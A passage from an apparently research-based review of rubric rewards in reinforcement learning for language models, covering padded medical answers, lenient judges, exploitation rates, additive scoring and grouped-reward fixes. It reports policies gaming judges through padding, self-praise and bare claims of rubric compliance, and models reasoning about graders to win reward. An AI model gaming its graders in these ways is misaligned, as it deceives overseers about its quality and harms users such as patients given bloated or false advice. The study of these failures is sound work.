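The drop in factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than a higher rate of false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues followed 200 questions through eight stages of training. As the answers to a question met more presence criteria, they tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false barely changed (−0.01). The judges' instructions tie the correctness rating to the number of errors, with one or two wrong claims earning a 5 and three or four earning a 3. An answer that nearly triples in length at the same error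 rate will therefore get a lower rating. This is still bad for patients, who have more false statements to act on.

The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench. The judges preferred the trained model on about 68% of the prompts without ties when they had the rubric, and the untrained model on about 57% when they didn't. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects to HealthBench's rubrics, which contain more absence criteria. But those rubrics can't explain the smaller drop in the rubric-free ratings, because the model had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases and the rubric-free judges never saw HealthBench's. A likelier reason is that the answers grew less on HealthBench questions, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

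A weak training judge makes the damage worse. With GPT-4o-mini supplying the reward, the overall rating in medicine fell by more than twice as much as with GPT-OSS-120B. But the strong judge didn't eliminate the problem in either domain tested. It came closest in science, where the trained model still won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

### What the rubrics paid for

To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical prompts by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence criteria 8.6%, and criteria that fitted neither group 1.1%. This table shows each category's share of the weight and how often the two models met its criteria.

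| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of named items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
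| Freedom from errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The criteria that asked for disclaimers showed the largest increase. The trained model met them more than twice as often as the untrained one, but its safety rating fell slightly. This is the closest the data come to showing that the model added disclaimers nobody needed, but it is only suggestive. The safety rating covers the whole answer, so some useful disclaimers could have offset new risks elsewhere in the text.

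Much of the improvement was substantive. About half of the rubrics' weight is on specific statements, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The trained model made more of these statements, and a reader could learn from them. Its answers could serve the purpose of many criteria and still be worse overall, because it surrounded the useful statements with material that no criterion penalized. Such padding and superficial satisfaction of the criteria both raise the score without a matching gain in quality, and the reversal doesn't show how much each contributed.

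The weights show why a policy would learn to add material rather than remove faults. The untrained model already met about half of the absence criteria, and removing every remaining fault listed in these rubrics would have raised the score by only about 4 points out of 100. Gains on presence criteria raised it by about 13.

### Testing the argument

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that answers get worse because a rubric's writer can list what a good answer should contain, but not all the ways it might become misleading, bloated or subtly false. On their account, most of the reward therefore goes to what an answer includes, so training teaches the policy to add material and does little to discourage errors and padding. They note that their evidence for this is correlational and that they trained only one seed per configuration, so some of the results could be an accident of a particular run.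 Later experiments allow more direct tests of parts of the argument.

The finding that rubrics mostly reward presence seems secure, at least for these datasets. A language model sorted the criteria, and some of its choices are debatable. One example of a style criterion requires "clear, jargon-free language", which could equally count as requiring the absence of jargon. But even if every style criterion were counted as an absence criterion, presence criteria would still carry about 79% of the weight. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, presence had a 76.1% share and absence 22.5%. Rubrics for research reports appear to lean the same way. DeepRubric's criteria, for example, require a report to contain facts, reasoning or comparison.

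Nobody can list every possible false statement about pregnancy, but one sentence can forbid all of them. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Eat Your Precision*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical dataset, with a different training judge, and first reproduced the reversal. With the standard reward, the trained model met more presence criteria (35.3%, up from 20.3%) but fewer absence criteria (37.2%, down from 40.4%). When GPT-5.4 compared the two models without a rubric, the trained model beat the untrained one only 3.1% of the time.

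They then added two general criteria to every rubric. One required every part of the answer to be necessary, with no repetition or padding, and the other required every claim to be correct and supported. The win rate rose only to 4.3%. In a separate run, they gave the existing absence criteria more weight, and the win rate rose to 8.5%. In both runs, the answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

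So naming the faults, or giving them more weight, was not enough. One likely reason is that a long answer almost always contains at least one unnecessary sentence. If all 16 answers to a question fail the criterion, it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, and the policy is not rewarded for writing two unnecessary sentences instead of twenty.

Ryu and colleagues had more success with a reward that measures how much padding an answer contains. They split each answer into sentences and had the judge determine what share were both necessary and factually correct. They combined this share, the answer's *precision*, with its coverage of the rubric so that a very high value on one could not make up for a very low value on the other. The model trained with this reward beat the untrained one 68.0% of the time. Its answers averaged 3,533 characters, compared with 9,195 under the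 standard reward and 2,432 before training.

Ryu and colleagues changed the reward, and the answers became shorter. This is much better evidence that the lack of a penalty for extra material contributes to the problem than the correlation Mahmoud and colleagues had found. In their study, answers grew longer as they met more presence criteria, with a correlation of 0.53, but not as they met more absence criteria. Any two quantities that both increase during training will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. The main caveat to Ryu and colleagues' result is that GPT-5.4 judged the answers partly on correctness and conciseness, which are close to what the new reward measured.

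*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested, without any training, how extra material affects the score. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, inserted a recommendation for a high-risk test that the patient didn't need, and scored the answers again. The standard reward rose by only 0.3 points, because no criterion prohibited the test.

In one of Ryu and colleagues' examples, a user asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there was a medicine for it. The model trained with the standard reward answered the question, wished the user well and signed its name, Qwen. It then added a note and signed again, wrote a more detailed version of the same answer and signed a third time, and began a section of "detailed medication guidance". By then it had listed the antihistamine cetirizine four times. In a physics example, the model correctly calculated the work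 done by a force as 2π, then added a verification step that did not verify the result. The step wrongly called the force field conservative, which would have made the answer zero. The model then returned to 2π and said the field was not conservative after all.

Judging without the rubric, GPT-5.4 rated the precision-trained model's short answers as more complete than the long ones (5.73 against 5.34). Under the rubric, the long answers covered slightly more (35.7% against 32.5%).

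### How far to trust the rubric-free judges

The last step, that the additions make the answers worse, is the least certain because it depends on what the judges were looking for. "Rubric-free" means only that they didn't see the criteria for the particular question. Mahmoud and colleagues still instructed them to rate conciseness, to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a response that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they favor the untrained model's short answers.

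Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for their main results, then tried a different set on some of their models. One model, trained with precision criteria written in advance for each question, beat the untrained model 20.7% of the time under the first set and 88.6% under the second. Its answers averaged about 6,700 characters, nearly three times the length of the untrained model's, so the second set evidently penalized length far less. Ryu and colleagues don't report a result for the standard reward under the second set, so we can't tell how much of the 3.1% figure depends on the wording of the instructions.

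The best independent support comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which used a different model, Qwen3-4B, and repeated the training with three seeds. This table shows how often two judges, given no rubric, preferred the untrained model.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

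In medicine, the reversal holds across models, seeds and judges. It doesn't appear in writing or dialogue, where both judges preferred the trained model. In science, the two judges reached almost opposite conclusions, so either result alone would have been misleading. The paper also disputes the cause, attributing much of the medical reversal to how the points are added up rather than to what the rubrics leave out.

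None of the three studies recruited people to compare whole answers. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against medical and science experts on whether an answer met individual criteria, and agreement was about 0.80 in macro F1. Judges can be good at that and still weigh accuracy against length differently from a patient or a physician.

It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to research-writing agents, because none of these models searched for sources or wrote full reports. The incentive to add material should be similar, since the agents' rubrics also mostly list things to include. But how much additions hurt a report will vary more, because some readers want breadth and may find an extra section with a useful source worth having. ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, is the closest test, and its results conflict. GPT-5.4 preferred Ryu and colleagues' standard-reward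 model to the untrained one only 16.1% of the time, even though training had raised rubric coverage from 48.3% to 64.4%. GPT-5.4's instructions favored short, accurate answers, though, and someone preparing a literature review might have chosen differently.

### Gaming without intent

The padding in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments did not have to be deliberate. During training, the policy received only the question, while the judge received the rubric, so the policy could not have been working through a list of criteria.

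Some larger models reason about how their work will be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, calls a model *reward-seeking* if it acts on what it believes its grader rewards. In one test, the researchers asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt suggested that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

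Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model may habitually skip difficult software tests without thinking about reward, and a reward-seeking model may behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behavior. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it is seeking reward, because the model can act on a belief it never writes down. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), therefore defines reward-seeking by how much a change in the model's beliefs about the grader changes its behavior.

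To measure reward-seeking, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and the user or developer preferred another. The other set swapped these preferences. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the model is reward-seeking. The researchers applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning without safety training, and the later versions followed the grader more than the early ones did. Whether the late version broke a promise in order to finish a task also depended heavily on which choice it believed the grader rewarded.

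In March 2026, OpenAI published another study of o3, which found that the model reasoned more and more about grading and oversight during this kind of training, while observed successful reward hacking remained very rare. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic also reported, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled.

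None of this work involved rubrics for research reports. But a reward-seeking agent could include tables, disclaimers and long source lists because it guesses that graders like them. Its reports might look just like those of a model that had picked up the same habits without that reasoning. Penalizing pointless tables should weaken a simple habit, but Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeking agent against a fault may change only what it believes the grader rewards, and it could then look for something else that scores well.

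## Judges that give credit for what is not there

A policy can also game a rubric with the right requirements if the judge passes reports that don't meet them. In the data-centre example, explaining why forecasts differ is worth three points. Report A doesn't explain this, but suppose it contains the sentence "Forecasts differ widely" and the judge accepts that. A's score rises from 0.7 to 1.0, while B, which has a real explanation, stays at 0.6. In the same GRPO group of four, A's advantage is now about +1.7 and B's falls from 0 to about −0.4, so training makes the empty sentence more likely and the real explanation less likely.

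A judge's random mistakes favor no particular way of writing, so they mostly cancel out over many updates. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more harmful. If a judge accepts any sentence on the right topic, for example, a policy that writes more of those sentences will keep scoring higher. When a judge wrongly fails a good passage, the policy loses some points. Wrongly passing an empty passage does more harm because it gives the policy an easier way to earn points.

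### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues measured these mistakes in the same project that compared verdicts with and without the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, pairing medical or science questions with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. The three frontier models from that comparison, acting as reference judges, then scored the trained models' answers against the same rubrics. The answers, rubrics and scoring formula were the same, so any gap between the two scores came from the judges.

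All the judges received the same instructions. They had to explain each verdict and pass a criterion with several parts only if the answer met every part. The only exception was that an answer did not need to include every example listed after a phrase like "such as".

Before training, the team had a range of models mark the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 questions in each domain and compared their verdicts with the reference judges' majority verdict. This table shows four of these models. "Wrongly passed" and "wrongly failed" are shares of all criteria.

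| Judge | Domain | Agreement | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medicine | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| | Science | 90.8% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

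The weaker judges were mostly too lenient. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed more than four criteria for each one it wrongly failed. It is a realistic choice of judge, since Gunjal and colleagues trained with it and GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, came within two points of GPT-OSS-120B, so a good judge may not have to be large. However, Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy with GPT-OSS-20B.

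Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passed more than a third of the medical criteria. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* used the same model to grade research plans, and experts still preferred the trained model's plans. A judge that is very lenient on one task can evidently still be useful on another.

These figures measure agreement with other language models. The differences between judges were smaller when their verdicts were compared with those of medical and science experts. GPT-OSS-120B matched the reference judges with a macro F1 of about 0.80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. GPT-4o-mini's scores are close to the agreement Sharma and colleagues found between model judges and people on research reports, though the two tests used different material.

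A gap of four to six points can still matter, because the experts marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against these judges. During training, a policy learns to produce more of whatever its judge wrongly accepts, so a judge can be much less accurate at the end of a training run than it is on ordinary answers.

### The exploitation rate

When the training judge's score rises, some of the rise may be real improvement and some may be undeserved credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, the policy answers the same 300 test questions and the training judge marks the answers. The calculation starts with the criteria that the judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. It then finds which of these newly credited criteria all three reference judges reject, and divides their weight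 by the weight of all the newly credited criteria:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, N_i(t)\, J_i(t)}{\sum_i w_i\, N_i(t)}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, $N_i(t)$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited it at checkpoint $t$, and $J_i(t)$ is 1 if every reference judge rejects it.

Suppose that between two checkpoints the training judge starts to credit a report's table (2 points), source list (2 points) and explanation of why forecasts differ (3 points). All three reference judges accept the table, two reject the source list, and all three reject the explanation. A credit counts as exploitation only if all three reject it, so the exploitation rate is 3 out of 7 points, or 43%. This rule makes the measure conservative, since some credits that only two judges reject are probably mistakes too.

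| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, nearly two-thirds of the newly credited weight went to rubric items that no reference judge accepted.

The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than its rise. Newly credited criteria include many borderline cases, where judges make more mistakes and a slight change of wording can flip the verdict. That may be why the rate in science was already 63% at the start. These flips may also explain part of the rise, because they make up more of the new credit once a policy runs out of real improvements, even if it has learned no new way to fool the judge.

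With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reference judges' score in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or very close to it. So the policy made real improvements in the first half of training, but in the second half only the weak judge's score improved. With GPT-OSS-120B, the training and reference scores rose together.

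The weak judge also led to longer answers. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, they grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times. This is probably because, when a judge accepts loosely related text, each additional paragraph gives the policy another chance to earn points.

Calculating the exploitation rate is expensive because three frontier models must mark every answer at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also devised a warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which is computed from the policy's own probabilities alone.

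### A different benchmark and larger policies

The reference judges could share a bias that makes the weak judge look worse than it is. To check for this, the team tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training judge | Before training | Highest score | Score at step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.277 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 | 0.319 (step 350) | 0.316 |

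The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked early and then declined, as it had with the reference judges. The paper reports a loss of 25% of the gain, but its listed scores give about 19%. The model still met more of the physicians' criteria than before training.

The decline on HealthBench matches the reference judges' verdict, and Mahmoud and colleagues take it as confirmation that the policy's quality fell. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and a high score on it doesn't guarantee a better answer. The medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its HealthBench gain, yet it usually lost to the untrained model when the judges had no rubric.

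The team then repeated the medical run, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The larger models earned higher scores from the reference judges, so they did meet more of the criteria. But their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so using a more capable policy did not protect against a weak judge. All three policies belong to one model family and none is close to the frontier, so the result is little evidence about how a much stronger policy would behave with a much stronger judge.

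### Three kinds of mistake

The exploitation rate counted 53,447 undeserved credits across the four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then wrote a sentence on why the training judge was wrong, without mentioning the subject matter. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences into three kinds of mistake, each with two varieties, and a smaller model sorted the cases. The examples in this table are invented for the data-centre question.

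| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepting part of a compound criterion** | **36.0%** | | |
| One condition missing | 32.9% | Gives a forecast for 2030 and names the organisation behind it | A forecast with no organisation named |
| Too few items | 3.1% | Explains at least three causes of growth | An explanation of two |
| **Inferring what the report leaves out** | **34.6%** | | |
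| Claim never stated | 17.9% | States that the forecasts assume different growth in AI | Two forecasts side by side |
| Support missing | 16.6% | Explains why the highest forecast is unlikely | A statement that it is unlikely |
| **Matching too loosely** | **29.4%** | | |
| Related but different idea | 8.3% | Gives the electricity that data centres will use in a year | The maximum power they will be able to draw |
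| Right topic only | 21.1% | Explains why forecasts differ | "Forecasts differ widely" |

The judges' most common mistake is passing an answer that meets only one of a criterion's two conditions, which their instructions explicitly ruled out. Repeating the instruction more firmly may not help much. Splitting the criterion in two might help more, because the judge would then have to give a separate verdict on each condition.

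The categories overlap. If a criterion requires a recommendation with a reason and the reason is missing, the mistake could count as either a missing condition or missing support. The paper reports no human check of the sorting, so the near-even split between the three categories is only a rough guide.

Some of the 53,447 cases may not be mistakes. Suppose a report sets out the assumptions behind two forecasts in adjacent columns but never says that these assumptions explain why the forecasts differ. Many readers would see the connection, and a judge could reasonably give credit for it. The reference judges might still deny credit because the report never states it. The experts' verdicts don't settle whether such cases are mistakes, because the experts judged other models' answers to other questions.

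GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and barely changed between domains or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the mistakes reflect fundamental limitations of rubric-based judging rather than the weaknesses of a particular model.

The evidence supports only the weaker claim that a stronger judge makes fewer mistakes of all three kinds without eliminating any of them. Mistakes fell sevenfold, which hardly suggests a fixed limit. The similar mix of mistakes might also come from the rubrics, since both judges marked the same sort of criteria under the same instructions. When a criterion requires a specific statement, a judge can credit it wrongly in only a few cases: the report contains part of the statement, implies it, or says something else on the same topic. Two judges with very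 different weaknesses could therefore make the three kinds of mistake in similar proportions.

The percentages also don't show whether the two judges fail on the same criteria. Requiring both to agree would remove many of the undeserved credits if they fail on different criteria, but would add cost for little benefit if they fail on the same ones. A stable mix also doesn't mean that the policy learned no particular tricks, because a stock phrase that earned undeserved credit on hundreds of questions would just add to the count of answers on the right topic.

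### Answers that vouch for themselves

In most of these cases, the judge gives credit to ordinary text that falls short of a criterion. Policies have also learned to write sentences that serve only to influence the judge.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on a mixture of instruction following, creative writing and emotionally sensitive conversation. In early runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The team examined answers with unusually high rewards, then wrote a rule against opening with praise for the user's question ("This is a great question") and against praising the answer itself, for example in a closing note calling it well structured or comprehensive.

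Under this rule, any answer with either habit gets a reward of zero, however good the rest is. This is much harsher than a small deduction, which a policy could offset by satisfying other criteria. The rule is also quite narrow. An answer can still call artificial intelligence an interesting field, for instance, because that praises the subject rather than the question.

Huang and colleagues report that training became more stable and could continue longer, but they give no figures for the effect of the rule alone. They call the filter deterministic, yet the version they publish is a set of instructions for a language model, which can make mistakes. The filter also covers only habits the team had already noticed.

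*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow long, complicated instructions. During early experiments, the model added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge rewarded them. In response, the team added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring a clean answer without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requiring that the last sentence be complete. They also trained a better judge.

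The judge began as another copy of Llama 4 Maverick. It first learned to imitate human annotators' verdicts and reasons on about 5,000 prompts, then was rewarded through reinforcement learning for matching the experts' verdicts on about 14,000 more. Its agreement with people, measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 on the same test. A developer with enough human verdicts for training can therefore improve a weak judge considerably.

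The evidence that these measures stopped the gaming consists of individual examples. In one, a teacher asks for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The policy trained without the two extra criteria adds a note after most jokes listing the requirements the joke meets. It then declares the whole set suitable, revises one joke and repeats the set several times. The policy trained with the extra criteria gives five jokes and stops.

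In the other example, a parent wants a birthday invitation written as if by a friendly dragon, with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the original judge writes the invitation, miscounts its exclamation points and rewrites the text again and again. The policy trained with the improved judge writes one clean invitation, but with ten exclamation points. Training with the improved judge removed the self-evaluation here, but the policy still broke an instruction that a simple program could have checked.

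He and colleagues say that the two extra criteria fully addressed the problem in their experiments. But self-evaluation appeared on a much larger scale in later work on science questions, *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). A large model was shown the rubric and told to write answers that would maximize the score. A small Qwen2.5 model learned to imitate those answers, then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the small model's answers for containing mentions of the rubric or assurances about the answer's correctness, structure or length.

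One question required deriving a formula in statistical physics. The policy's answer stated that it provided the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. It received a perfect score. A model trained by a different method wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

Wang and colleagues then had the same judge re-mark the flagged answers with an added instruction to give no credit for bare claims of correctness or compliance. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so more than half of the original score came from a weakness in the judge that one instruction could largely correct. Qwen3-32B could detect empty claims but did not do so by default. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, kept passing half-met criteria despite an explicit instruction not to. An added instruction seems to work best when someone has already identified the trick and it is easy to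 spot.

The new marking barely changed the other method's score, which went from 0.894 to 0.889. But the team re-marked only the answers that the search had flagged, which were 1.7% of that method's output, so this result doesn't show whether the stricter instruction harms honest answers.

That other method is called *on-policy distillation*. The small model writes its own answer and, at each word, learns to match the next-word probabilities of a larger model that can see the rubric. Reinforcement learning follows as before. Wang and colleagues suggest that the small model is less likely to pick up claims of compliance this way, because it never copies whole answers written to maximize a score. In another run, they kept the ordinary imitation stage but dropped the instruction to maximize the score. Reinforcement learning then produced a different hack, in which the policy wrote outlines of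 answers and the judge credited them as if the content were there.

In the final comparisons, GPT-4o-mini had to quote the passage that met each criterion about content, and each quotation was checked to make sure it appeared in the answer. This safeguard was used only to evaluate the finished models. Using it during training would be a stronger test, because the policy could then adapt to it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced self-praise by adding a bonus for it to the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes two precautions that could make such claims less effective. A program checks every criterion that a program can check, and the judge sees only the material it needs for each of the others. An answer's claim to be 7,000 words long would not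 affect a program that counts the words. A judge deciding whether a table compares three forecasts could be shown the table without the paragraph that calls it comprehensive.

These precautions work less well for criteria that depend on the whole report, such as whether its argument is coherent. A quotation also shows only that the report contains those words. A judge that accepts "Forecasts differ widely" as an explanation could quote the sentence accurately and still wrongly award the three points.

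## How adding up points lets easy requirements pay for hard ones

In the data-centre example, Report A's table and source list outweigh its missing explanation. An additive reward allows this *compensation*, in which a report makes up for failing one criterion by meeting others, even if the one it fails is what the reader most needed.

### Why easy criteria attract training

Suppose all the weights are positive and the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$. The expected reward, and the rate at which it rises as the policy gets better at criterion $i$, are

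$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Raising the chance of meeting a criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to that criterion's share of the total weight, regardless of how hard the criterion is or what else the report gets right. In the data-centre rubric, the explanation has a weight of 0.3 and the table 0.2. If a stretch of training could raise the chance of a table from 10% to 90%, the expected reward would rise by 0.16. If the same effort raised the chance of a real explanation only from 10% to 20%, the gain would be 0.03. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a medical example in which a correct decision about urgency earns the same as a reminder to stay hydrated, even though the model can produce the reminder with almost no effort.

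GRPO strengthens this tendency to favor easy requirements. If a policy writes a real explanation in one of every hundred reports, only about 8% of groups of eight reports will contain one. In the other groups, every report fails the explanation criterion, so that criterion has no effect on training.

However, a report with both the table and the explanation still scores highest, so leaving out the explanation never increases an additive reward. It only lowers the reward slightly. For training to make reports worse, the easy material must also do some harm, for example by making the important part harder to find.

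Giving hard criteria more weight does not reliably stop a model from favoring the easy ones. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics, coding and tool use with several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. When one objective was much easier than the others, the model often maximized it regardless of the weights. Giving the easy reward only after the model had earned the hard one worked better.

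The reward for meeting a criterion also depends on how well the judge can tell whether an answer meets it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *gain* as the judge's average score for answers that truly meet it minus its average score for answers that don't. The weight multiplied by the gain is the number of points that meeting the criterion adds on average. Suppose a criterion worth three points requires an explanation, and the judge accepts every real explanation but also accepts two-thirds of empty ones. The gain is one-third, so writing a real explanation instead of an empty one adds an average of one point rather than three.

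Equalizing the gains doesn't solve this. When Fan and colleagues equalized them using the correct labels, with Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because scaling up a criterion the judge can barely assess also scales up the judge's mistakes.

### More coverage, worse advice

The main experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions with an additive reward. The researchers then measured *coverage* and *appropriateness* on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, agreed on by physicians, for whether the answer makes the right decision for this user. Training used neither set of criteria, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

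Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, neither of which rewards breadth. Under one criterion, an emergency referral must not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care. The other requires the answer to ask for missing information or to give advice for the likely scenarios.

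The researchers saw the incentive when they edited the untrained model's answers. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the score by 1.1, so noise in the judge's scoring could explain all of that drop. Adding correct, relevant but unrequested material raised the score by 22.7 points, about three times as much as naming an item, so the reward encouraged real elaboration even more than naming items without analysis.

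### Other possible causes

Length might explain the low appropriateness scores, since the trained answers averaged 11,700 characters and the untrained ones 3,000. When the researchers halved the response limit, the answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. Those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they were equally short. The researchers' alternative reward, described below, gives better evidence about the effect of length. It produced answers of 9,800 characters, which were longer than the shortened ones but scored higher on appropriateness, at 36.8.

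A stronger KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from the original model, raised appropriateness to 49.3. But coverage reached only 28.4, so the penalty worked mostly by preventing learning. Weaker penalties left appropriateness between 25.8 and 27.9. Reweighting the rubric didn't help either. Appropriateness was 25.3 after tripling the weight of critical criteria, removing points for formatting and duplicates, and penalizing needless tests.

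The training data also seems an unlikely cause. A model trained to imitate RubricHub's example answers scored 66.3, well above the untrained model. Each of those answers had the highest rubric score of six candidates, so rubrics can help select good examples without causing this collapse. The imitation-trained model also did about as well on coverage as the model trained with the researchers' best reward, though it lost about five points on each of two exams, MedQA and GPQA-Diamond.

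GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven of the study's models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the ranking doesn't depend on one evaluator, but the size of the fall does. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, recorded a loss of 8.2 points rather than 28.1. On about 45% of the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite passed the trained model's answer when DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it, up from 27.5% before training. Some of the collapse may therefore come from the policy learning what the Doubao judges wrongly accept. The researchers varied the judge only when evaluating finished models, so their controls don't exclude this.

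### Counting criteria only in groups

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as recognizing an emergency and then choosing tests. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. This is a *conjunctive* rule. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, which for a penalty means avoiding the fault, and 0 otherwise. Let $W_g$ be the total weight of the criteria in group $g$, ignoring minus signs, and $W$ the total for all the groups. The reward is then

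$$R_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{1}{W} \sum_g \Big( W_g \prod_{i \in g} c_i \Big)$$

A single failure makes the product zero, so the whole group earns nothing. If the policy meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, the rate for criterion $i$ in group $g$ becomes

$$\text{rate}_i = \frac{W_g}{W} \prod_{j \in g,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

Improving on one criterion now raises the expected reward in proportion to how often the policy meets the rest of the group. Suppose the range, the drivers and the explanation form a group worth 6 of the 10 points in the data-centre rubric, and the policy supplies the range 90% of the time, the drivers 90% and the explanation 10%. The expected reward rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.49, as the explanation's success rate rises, but only 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.05, as the range's does. Improving the explanation therefore adds nine times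 as much reward as an equal improvement in the range, compared with one and a half times under the additive reward.

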